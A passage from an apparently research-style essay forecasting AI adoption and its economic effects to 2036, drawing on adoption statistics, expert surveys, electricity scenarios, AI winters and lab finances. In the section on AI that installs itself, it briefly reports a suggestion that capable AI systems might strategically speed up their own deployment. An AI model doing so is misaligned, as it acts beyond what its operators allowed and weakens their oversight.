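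Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use a capability once it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that selected a thinking model automatically, and use rose sharply. The long period of low use despite a large gain in capability supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the later rise supports Edelman, because a change in the product overcame users' habits almost at once. OpenAI could do this because nobody had to retrain, sign a contract or ask a regulator.

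#### Systems that can do a whole job

Factories had to change around the electric motor because all it did was turn. A system that could do a whole job might instead fit into the existing workplace. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI might adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to restructure jobs around them.

Firms know how to bring in new workers by giving them an account, access to files, a few weeks of training and a manager. If an AI system could learn a job from the same materials, adopting it might take as long as hiring someone, which is months at most. This is the best reason to think that a broad enough breakthrough would be adopted faster than a better version of today's tools.

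The obstacle is that much of what an employee needs to know is not in any file. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of AI depend on giving the model the right context, and that some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise before they can supply it. New employees learn what isn't in the files by asking colleagues and watching what happens. An AI system that could do the same would remove most of this obstacle, but one that was only better at solving the problems it was given would remove little of it.

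Liability is harder to avoid. A hospital's doctors are licensed professionals who are answerable for their mistakes, but a hospital that installs an AI system has to decide who is answerable for the system's mistakes, even if it could pass every medical exam.

#### AI that installs itself

In the podcast with Edelman, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, suggested that a firm without the software to connect AI to its work could ask the AI to write it, and Edelman agreed. Sarma and colleagues go further and raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems could strategically speed up their own deployment. Either could shorten the third and fourth stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

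The time saved depends on how much of a project is technical work. Suppose a hospital needs two years to introduce a new system, half for technical work and half for approvals and staff training. If AI did the technical work ten times as fast, the project would still take about thirteen months. An accounting firm that doesn't need a regulator's approval might go from a year to a few weeks. Even when AI can write the code that connects it to a database, a person with authority still has to grant it access.

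The developers' behaviour suggests that integration still needs people. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. Mint's column *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) describes a joint venture, Ode, through which Anthropic places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. If Claude could do this work alone, Anthropic would have little reason to pay engineers for it. But this evidence is about current systems, and a breakthrough is by definition a large departure from them.

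#### Competition

Slow firms may also lose business to faster ones. The Mint columnist expects that a few banks with vastly better chatbots would put pressure on the rest. Sevilla predicted that software firms would keep engineers to check AI-written code because customers worry about security. Edelman replied that rivals without those engineers would offer similar products for much less.

Competition spreads AI quickly where start-ups can open without permission and customers can switch easily, but slowly in fields such as electricity supply and surgery. It can also increase the use of AI without much benefit to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services as an example of productivity gains feeding an arms race. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to produce more documents, the case may cost as much as before. This is a reason to expect more deployment of AI but smaller benefits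 from it.

Even if every firm wanted to use a breakthrough system, it would need computers to run on. Edelman expected infrastructure to limit deployment more than users' reluctance would. If the new system needed much more computation for each task, its owner would have to ration access until suppliers built more capacity, and a very large data centre takes two to three years to build.

### "This time is different"

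A reader asked Brooks whether technology cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might spread in ten years rather than 20 to 50. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said everyone had made it in all of his examples. He saw no reason to believe that cycles were getting shorter, except a wish to be living at a special moment.

Brooks is right about the burden of proof. People expected rapid change from most of the technologies he lists, and a forecaster who knew only that enthusiasts were excited about a new one should expect it to take decades. But he chose the examples, and a list that included smartphones or the web would have a shorter average time.

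The reply also addresses people's motives, not the specific reasons AI might spread faster. Brooks accepts one of those reasons in his own essay when he says that software needs little supply chain if the machines to run it already exist. Few people had a computer that could run Unix in 1985, while several billion people today have a phone that can run ChatGPT.

Brooks may be wrong about how quickly people will adopt AI but still right about how slowly it will reshape the economy. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of 20 years for software unless mass adoption also requires firms to rebuild their operations around it. Even if AI reached every office in ten years, reshaping the economy could still take the 50 years he estimates.

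Narayanan and Kapoor state more clearly what would count against them. In a footnote, they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, speeding up its own progress by improving its own design. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already contributes to faster development. Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. That holds for the need for a medical licence, but less well for unreliable answers or the cost of integration, which depend on the system itself.

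According to a comment in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026. By August 2026 there was little sign of such an assistant in ordinary use. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents that often.

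### Adoption from 2024 to 2026

AI improved quickly enough from 2024 to 2026 to provide a rough test of whether rapid progress speeds up deployment. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best model scored about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, released 21 months apart, differ by about 16 points.

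The measures of use grew at very different speeds.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI | 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 |
| American employees using AI at work | 20%, 2023 | 40%, 2025 |
| ChatGPT users | 200 million, about early 2024 | 800 million a week, late 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6 billion, 2024 | Over $40 billion, August 2026 |
| Large firms expanding their use of agents | 27%, 2025 | 40%, 2026 |

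The figures for firms come from the Census Bureau, which asked the same question both times. Appel and colleagues report the figures for employees, which come from the polling company Gallup. The earlier ChatGPT figure is from Narayanan and Kapoor and may not count weekly users. Sherwood News and The Business Times reported the revenue. The last row is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which covers firms with revenue above $1 billion.

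Firm adoption rose by four percentage points in eight months, an increase of more than a fifth, which is fast for that period but not a rush of new adopters. At the index's recent pace, capabilities gained about nine points over the same months, more than half the gap between GPT-4 and o1. Nobody knows how much adoption would have grown if capabilities had not improved, since sales efforts, lower prices and growing familiarity would also have attracted firms.

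Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure in August, under seven weeks earlier, was about $40 billion, a rise so steep that the two figures may have been calculated differently. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Even with the lower figure for OpenAI, the laboratories' revenue grew far faster than the number of firms using AI.

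#### Why the measures disagree

The Census figure counts a firm once, however much AI it uses, while revenue rises with every additional task. Much of the recent revenue growth therefore probably came from existing AI users using much more of it, especially for software development. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up 36% of Claude conversations and an even larger share of Claude's use within software built by firms and developers.

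Employees can use AI even when their employer has not adopted it, and large firms, which employ more people, adopt AI more often. Both facts help explain how 40% of employees could use AI at work while only 18% of firms did.

The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, put the share of working hours spent using it at only 0.5 to 3.5%. If the same share of workers used it, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it. Appel and colleagues describe AI's adoption speed as unprecedented, while Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls it entirely normal. Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure.

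Daily life has changed even less than work. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (September 2026), who works on AI models, called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thought the revolution might take a century.

#### More code, but few more products

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

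A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be true. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. If AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%, because design, testing, review and approval would take up the remaining time. A breakthrough in writing code would therefore increase releases less than programmers' experience of it might suggest. A system that also did the testing and review would raise s, which would raise the limit on releases.

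The calculation uses coding activity as a measure of speed, but it may not be a good one. Programmers who can produce code easily may write more of it for the same product, or start projects they never release. Another explanation for the missing downloads is that people have only so much use for new apps.

McKinsey's survey has a similar pattern. The share of large firms expanding their use of agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Better AI increased use within a year without increasing profits, as the history of electrification would suggest. This does not support the claim that use itself takes decades.

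These years are an imperfect test of a breakthrough. The improvement came in many steps, and firms may have put off projects because they expected a better model soon. The July Census figure also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. More fundamentally, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Tools that help with parts of a job may spread slowly for reasons that would not apply to a system able to do all of it. Employers did not yet have such a system from 2024 to 2026, so data from those years can't settle whether it would spread faster.

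### Early and late breakthroughs

A breakthrough late in a ten-year forecast leaves firms little time to respond. Its effect also depends on how many firms would have adopted AI anyway. If at most 80% of American firms will ever use AI, a logistic curve fitted to the two Census figures has a growth rate of about 0.4 a year and reaches 76% by mid-2036 without any breakthrough. Two survey results are weak evidence for a ten-year curve, but if the curve is roughly right, faster growth could add only four percentage points.

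The table compares this measure with two invented ones. The first is the share of working hours in which AI assists, which starts at 5% and has a ceiling of 60% and an r of 0.3. The second is the number of driverless taxis, which starts at 10,000 and grows by 30% a year. The breakthrough doubles each growth rate after a delay of one year for firms, two for working hours and three for taxis. The delay is longest for taxis because they require new factories and permits.

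| Measure after ten years | No breakthrough | Breakthrough in year two | Breakthrough in year eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Working hours with AI assistance | 39% | 55% | 39% |
| Driverless taxis | 138,000 | 389,000 | 138,000 |

The late breakthrough changes almost nothing in the table. It could still raise investment and chip orders before year ten, because those depend on what companies expect. The early breakthrough greatly changes the amount of work AI does and the number of taxis. These results depend on the length of the delays. If firms needed eight years to reorganise before their use of AI could grow faster, as some did with electricity, even the early breakthrough would leave working hours at 39%.

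A breakthrough that widened the range of jobs AI could do would have a larger effect than one that only sped up adoption. If the early breakthrough also raised the ceiling for working hours from 60% to 90%, the forecast would rise to 78% instead of 55%. Economists asked to assume rapid AI progress also had to judge how much work it would open up to AI.

Driverless taxis also start from a small base. If a fleet the size of Waymo's in San Francisco doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 4 million vehicles, under 2% of the roughly 290 million on American roads. That would transform the taxi business, but people would still do most of the driving.

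The delay would be shorter if the new software worked on machines already in use. Manufacturers can update many cars over the internet, so a system that could drive safely with a car's existing cameras might reach millions of vehicles within months of approval. A breakthrough in software for humanoid robots would take longer to spread because hardly anyone owns such a robot.

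## What do forecasters and models predict when told to assume slow or rapid progress?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, provides the most direct measurement of how much forecasts change with the assumed rate of AI progress.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Everyone first gave an unconditional forecast, then one assuming each of three rates of AI progress.

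### The scenarios and their probabilities

The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. The table lists some of the capabilities in each scenario and the average probability that each group assigned to that scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Outperforms all freelance software engineers |
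| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people do | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
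| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. Respondents therefore had to judge how much deployment would follow from each rate of progress.

The expert sample is small and may not be typical. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121. The survey took about eight hours to complete. Only two of the 69 economists came from a group of especially well-known economists, fewer than the researchers had hoped. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and continent barely changed the results, but it can't correct for bias if people with strong views on AI were more likely to take part.

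### Growth and employment

Each cell in the next table gives the median forecast under slow progress, then the unconditional forecast, then the forecast under rapid progress. The labour-force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

| | GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
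|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0 / 2.5 / 3.3% | 2.0 / 2.5 / 3.5% | 61.5 / 61.0 / 59.3% | 59.2 / 58.3 / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3 / 2.5 / 3.7% | 2.6 / 3.0 / 5.3% | 62.0 / 61.3 / 60.0% | 59.7 / 59.7 / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 / 2.5 / 3.7% | 2.2 / 2.5 / 4.0% | 62.1 / 62.0 / 59.0% | 59.1 / 58.2 / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.0 / 2.4 / 3.5% | 2.2 / 3.0 / 4.5% | 62.0 / 62.0 / 60.2% | 60.0 / 60.0 / 58.0% |

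The median economist expected annual growth to be 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress in the late 2020s, and 1.5 points higher in the late 2040s. The researchers calculate that the economists' forecasts imply a US economy 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in the unconditional case. The US has had such growth before, most recently from 1992 to 2001, when it grew by more than 3.5% a year over the decade. All four groups' median forecasts were far below the 30% annual growth that some economic models of advanced AI produce.

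Most of the fall in participation under slow progress comes from an ageing population. To estimate AI's share of the fall under rapid progress, the researchers compared the economists' scenarios for 2050. Participation falls from its early-2026 level of 62% by 7 points under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall under rapid progress, is the estimated effect of AI. In a population of 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people. The researchers rounded it to 10 million and warned that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

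#### Uncertainty within a single scenario

Even if economists knew how fast AI would progress, most of their uncertainty about growth would remain. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1.0% to 7.0%. This six-point range is four times the gap between the slow and rapid medians. For participation in 2050, the interval runs from 45.5% to 61.0%, nearly four times the corresponding gap.

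Much of this width comes from uncertainty about things other than AI. Wars, recessions and immigration policy would make growth in the 2040s hard to predict even if everyone knew what AI would be able to do. The economists' interval is 4.6 points wide when they aren't told to assume any particular pace of AI progress. When they are told to assume rapid progress, they forecast a larger economy and their interval widens by 1.4 points.

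The researchers measured the two effects by splitting the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' average forecasts

In the economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–29, 94.9% of the variance was within scenarios and 5.1% was between them. The between-scenario share would still be small if the economists had thought rapid progress more likely. The published figures imply that assuming rapid progress raised their average growth forecast by about one percentage point. With a gap of that size, the share would be only about 8% even if rapid progress had a probability of 50%.

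The researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario in this calculation because they had collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. Separating all three would raise the between-scenario share to roughly 9%, judging by the median forecasts. They also had to drop 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the fitted distributions were inconsistent.

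Disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance in their growth forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3%. Almost all the rest came from individual economists' own uncertainty. So two economists with different growth forecasts are much more likely to disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

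That conclusion depends on respondents having pictured similar systems when they read the same scenario. Each scenario combines office work with robotics, so someone who expected very capable software but clumsy robots had to choose the closest match. According to the researchers, people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. That would reduce the differences in what respondents pictured, but not eliminate them.

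In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the group that Murphy and colleagues survey, gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. This is consistent with the finding that beliefs about progress explain little of the variation in economic forecasts. It is only a rough check, because the two panels contain different people and the comparison doesn't show whether people who change their minds about AI progress also change their growth forecasts.

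### Forecasts of AI use

Economic growth is a poor measure of AI deployment. The same growth rate could come from many firms gaining a little from AI or from a few firms gaining a lot. Building data centres also adds to GDP before anyone uses them, and several economists expected much of AI's contribution to come from such investment rather than from greater efficiency.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also includes two questions that measure use more directly, one on the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI and one on AI's share of US electricity. The 2024 baselines were about 3.4% of hours and 1% of electricity. Each cell again gives the median under slow progress, the unconditional median and the median under rapid progress.

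| | Working hours, 2030 | Working hours, 2050 | Electricity, 2030 | Electricity, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 8 / 10 / 24% | 25 / 40 / 62% | 2.3 / 4.0 / 7.4% | 5 / 8 / 15% |
| AI experts | 10 / 12 / 25% | 22 / 30 / 60% | 3.0 / 5.0 / 8.5% | 6 / 10 / 19.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8 / 10 / 15% | 20 / 20 / 33% | 4.0 / 5.0 / 11.0% | 9 / 10 / 19.5% |
| General public | 9 / 12 / 25.5% | 20 / 30 / 54.5% | 3.0 / 5.0 / 10.0% | 6 / 10 / 20% |

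These forecasts depend far more on the rate of progress than the growth forecasts do. The economists' median forecast for working hours in 2030 is three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and their median for electricity is more than three times as high. Forecast GDP growth rises much less in proportion, from 2.0% to 3.3%. The economists seem to have believed that a jump in capabilities would quickly lead to more use, but that this would add only moderately to output.

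Compared with the economists' unconditional forecast for 2030, slow progress lowers the share of working hours by about a fifth, while rapid progress more than doubles it. The unconditional forecast was already close to the slow one because the economists gave slow and moderate progress a combined probability of 86%. But a forecaster who had expected rapid progress would cut the forecast by two thirds on learning that progress was slow.

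Ten years from now, 2036, falls between the survey's two dates, so the figures for that year must be interpolated. A straight line between the economists' medians gives 13% of working hours after slow progress, 19% unconditionally and 36% after rapid progress. An S-shaped curve through the same points, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 12%, 16% and 34%. The superforecasters' answers depend less on the speed of progress, and a straight line between them gives 12% after slow progress and 20% after rapid progress.

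Under rapid progress, superforecasters expected AI to be used less at work than economists did, but to consume more electricity. They could be right about both, because AI also consumes electricity when new models are trained and when people and machines use it outside working hours. The electricity forecasts may have clustered because the question came with several outside estimates, including one from Epoch AI that AI could use around 10% of American electricity by 2030.

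#### How firm the numbers are

Economists who assumed the same rapid progress still disagreed widely about how much AI would be used. The middle half of their forecasts for the share of working hours involving AI in 2030 ran from 13% to 40%. That threefold difference is as large as the one between the median forecasts for rapid and slow progress.

The medians are uncertain too, because each comes from about sixty economists. The 95% confidence interval for the unconditional median runs from 10.0% to 18.4% of working hours. That uncertainty may explain why the median from Murphy and colleagues' panel for the same year, 18%, looks much higher than the economists' 10%. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the intervals for the slow median (5.7% to 12.0%) and the rapid median (15.0% to 30.0%) do not overlap.

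The working-hours question could also understate deployment under rapid progress. It refers to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey that asks workers how often and for how long they use generative AI. The survey counts the hours a clerk spends using AI to process invoices, but if AI takes over all the invoices and the clerk leaves, there are no hours to count. This measure misses more AI use as AI takes over more work completely, so the true gap in deployment between slow and rapid progress could be wider than the table suggests.

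### Slow progress is not a stall

The slow scenario assumes more progress than a technical plateau would allow. In it, AI systems can unload dishwashers and do half of all one-day software jobs as cheaply and reliably as people, which is still an advance on what most respondents could use in late 2025. The economists' forecast of 8% of working hours therefore assumes that AI keeps improving, though less than expected, and the survey has no equivalent forecast for a plateau.

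Based on the survey, the median economist's forecast for AI use at work in 2030 under a plateau would lie roughly between 3.4% and 8%. This assumes that use wouldn't fall below its 2024 level and that a plateau would produce no more use than slow progress. The upper part of the range seems more likely, because adoption of existing systems would continue.

Progress since the survey has made the slow scenario harder to interpret. Today's AI might already exceed that scenario in software, where the best models can finish week-long tasks in tests, but fall short of it in household robots. Forecasting the effect of a plateau that starts now would require a new scenario with separate capability levels for each kind of work.

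The scenarios also describe progress only until 2030. An economist who assumed slow progress until then could still expect a breakthrough in 2031, and one who assumed rapid progress could expect a plateau. The forecasts for 2050 therefore show the effect of slow or rapid progress up to 2030, and they probably understate the effect of that pace continuing to 2050.

The scenario summaries don't mention investment, so the survey can't separate an investment slump from a technical failure. AI policy specialists, however, mentioned an investment bubble more often than any other group when they explained their growth forecasts, and one argued that disappointing AI would make it much harder for firms to raise more capital. The specialists' unconditional forecasts may therefore already allow for a crash.

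### Models that assume adoption

Economic models can give far larger differences between scenarios, depending on how much deployment the modeller assumes. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modelled modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, more than four times what the median economist expected under rapid progress.

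Much of the contrast probably comes from how the scenarios are defined. The extreme scenario makes an assumption about use, that AI will perform almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economists in the survey were given an assumption about capability instead, and concluded that AI would assist with 24% of working hours. Assisting with an hour of work also requires much less of AI than doing the work. Someone could accept all of the model's reasoning and still expect 3% growth in 2030 if they assume firms will need more than four years to hand over half of their office work.

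Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* projects much milder effects over a longer period. It models a central case and three alternatives, and estimates that the GDP of the G7 countries in 2060 could be 8% higher in the Breakthrough scenario and 4% lower in the Disappointment scenario. Over 34 years, the gap between those outcomes is only about a third of a percentage point of growth a year. In the central case, AI spreads steadily and raises American productivity by around 3.5% over the next decade.

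Adoption is an input here as well. The Breakthrough scenario assumes rapid adoption and labour markets flexible enough to absorb the change, so it doesn't cover a technical leap that firms ignore. Such models help estimate how a given amount of deployment would affect wages or output. Forecasters still need surveys or evidence about how firms behave to estimate how much deployment would follow from a given amount of progress.

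### Data-centre electricity in 2035

*Energy and AI*, an April 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects how much electricity the world's data centres will use in 2035 under four scenarios. They used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024.

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 | Difference from Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Present regulations and industry projections | About 1,200 TWh | – |
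| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer obstacles to building | Over 1,700 TWh | +42% |
| High Efficiency | Similar demand for computing, with more efficient equipment and software | About 970 TWh | −19% |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption and more bottlenecks | About 700 TWh | −42% |

The IEA's highest figure is about 2.4 times its lowest, a smaller ratio than between the economists' rapid and slow forecasts for AI's share of electricity in 2030. This is partly because the IEA counts all data centres, and services such as email, banking and video streaming will use power whatever happens to AI.

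Headwinds is the closest of the four cases to an investment slump, but it is mild, with electricity use in 2035 still about 70% higher than in 2024. It also combines weak demand, slow grid connections and scarce equipment, so the 500 TWh gap between it and the Base Case can't be attributed to any one of them. Energy planners can still use the total, but forecasters can't use the gap to estimate the effect of a credit squeeze alone.

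The High Efficiency case is easier to interpret because demand for computing stays roughly the same as in the Base Case, while electricity use is about a fifth lower. If consumption in 2035 came out at 970 TWh, someone who looked only at the electricity figures might conclude that AI adoption had fallen short, even if people used AI just as much and better chips explained the whole difference.

### How planners make scenarios

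Most published accounts of AI's future are sets of scenarios without probabilities. To make a set, a planner usually starts with a date and a decision, lists the forces that could affect the decision, and selects a few that are both important and hard to predict. The planner then sets those forces at different levels in each scenario, works out the consequences, drops combinations that contradict themselves, and writes a short account of how the world might reach each remaining outcome.

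What readers can learn from comparing scenarios depends on which factors vary between them. Hobbs and colleagues' OECD paper mainly varies the rate of technical progress, with four scenarios for 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because these scenarios form a scale, readers can judge where new evidence falls on it. For example, a model finishing longer tasks than expected counts against a stall. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios, adoption varies separately from progress, so readers cannot attribute the difference between two scenarios to a single cause.

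Scenario sets can also include a financial shock. In one of the scenarios published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, funding dries up. Such a scenario makes readers consider an event that trend lines leave out, but to turn it into a forecast for 2036, someone would have to specify how far funding falls, when, and for how long.

#### What scenarios without probabilities can support

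A scenario can show that an outcome is coherent, and it can also expose an assumption. For example, a company can learn that its plan depends on an adequate supply of chips, even if nobody knows how likely a shortage is.

A stalled future does not have a 25% chance just because it is one of four scenarios, and the middle scenario need not be the most probable. Readers easily make both mistakes, especially when one scenario is called the "base" case. Vivid detail can also mislead them, because each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written.

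The highest and lowest scenarios also do not mark the limits of what might happen. The 80% interval in the economists' survey can be tested, because over many such forecasts about one outcome in five should fall outside the interval. The IEA's range of 700 to 1,700 TWh has no probability attached. If the true figure turned out to be 600 TWh, that would show only that the agency's scenarios did not go low enough, not that the agency was wrong.

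Assigning probabilities to scenarios afterwards is hard because the scenarios rarely divide up all the possibilities. In 2030, for example, software might match one scenario and robots another. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* addresses this by asking which of its three scenarios a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. Exactly one scenario can be the best match, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Few other sets of scenarios have such a rule.

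Only some decisions require probabilities. Suppose a country's data centres will need 7, 12 or 17 gigawatts of power in 2036, and each unused gigawatt costs $1 billion while each missing one costs $3 billion. If the country builds 12 gigawatts, the worst outcome is a shortage of five, costing $15 billion. If it builds 17, the worst outcome is a surplus of ten, costing $10 billion. A government that wants only to limit its worst loss should therefore choose 17 over 12, whatever the probabilities. But if there is a 90% chance that demand will be 7 gigawatts and a 10% chance that it will be 17, building 12 costs $6 billion on average and building 17 costs $9 billion, so a government that wants the lower average cost should choose 12 over 17.

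## How likely is either shock, and how should a forecast weigh them?

A government that wants the lowest average cost needs probabilities for a slump and a breakthrough, but it can estimate them only roughly from history. AI has had two long funding collapses in about seventy years, and very large technical jumps are rare in most technologies. Rough estimates can still be good enough, because changing these probabilities often affects the average of a ten-year adoption forecast less than it affects the range.

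### The two AI winters

Official reviews helped to bring on the first AI winter. In 1966, a committee led by John R. Pierce gave the US government a very sceptical assessment of machine translation, and the government drastically cut funding for the field. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill was similarly sceptical of much of AI in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government stopped supporting AI research at most universities. The American military's research agency also cut its AI grants in the early 1970s, partly because Congress wanted it to favour projects with a direct military use. Funding returned around 1980, when companies became interested in expert systems.

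The second AI winter began in 1987 with the collapse of the market for Lisp machines. Government programmes in the United States and Japan then fell short of their aims and lost support. The dates given for the end of this winter range from 1993 to about 2000. Roger Schank and another leading researcher had warned of such a winter in 1984. They predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, that funders would then make deep cuts, and that serious research would finally end.

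Two AI winters in seventy years is about 3% a year. If winters start at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 25%. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 3% to 64%. The estimate also rises to 35% if the 1966 cut to machine translation funding counts as a separate winter.

The funders have changed as well. In the 1970s, a few public agencies paid for most AI research, so one critical review could end a country's programme. Private companies with paying customers now provide most of the money, and no committee can stop them all. But these companies depend on lenders and shareholders, who can all lose confidence at once. Sorescu and colleagues found share-price bubbles in 37 of 51 major innovations, which suggests that crashes are more common than the AI winters alone would imply. However, a crash in share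 prices need not reduce investment.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year.

Spending cannot keep growing at 80% a year for ten years. At that rate, $740 billion would become about $147 trillion in nine years, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Since a slump includes a fall in the growth of spending, some kind of slump before 2036 is close to certain. A forecast should instead estimate how likely spending is to fall outright, or to grow so slowly that developers have to abandon their plans.

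The next table shows how much less financial room the companies have than a year ago. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after its capital spending. The nine-month figures come from a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and the free cash flow figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic's figures come from its share-sale prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

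| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies, January–September | $257bn | $497bn |
| Cash from their operations, January–September | $402bn | $498bn |
| Free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, third quarter | $36bn | −$45bn |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half | $1.2bn | $16.3bn |
| Anthropic's computing costs, first half | $2.3bn | $9.0bn |

These figures weaken Todd's argument that share prices could crash without investment falling much. He relied on the large technology companies' steady revenues, but capital spending now takes nearly all their operating cash flow. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, but they have since stopped, so they cannot free up more cash that way. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta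 is considering $95 billion. A fall in share prices would make such sales more expensive for existing shareholders.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would then need still more outside money. That total would be at most about 62% above what the four companies expect to spend in 2026, so spending growth would slow.

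#### The laboratories

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this, but Reuters had itself reported $50 billion for September. Axios's figure of nearly $70 billion that month was therefore probably too high, or measured something else.

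OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about eight months of spending at that rate.

Anthropic is in better shape than its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 suggests. Of that loss, $72.4 billion is a non-cash charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it made its first operating profit between April and June. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year. But Anthropic has signed agreements, some of them conditional,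 worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, so it too needs revenue to keep growing.

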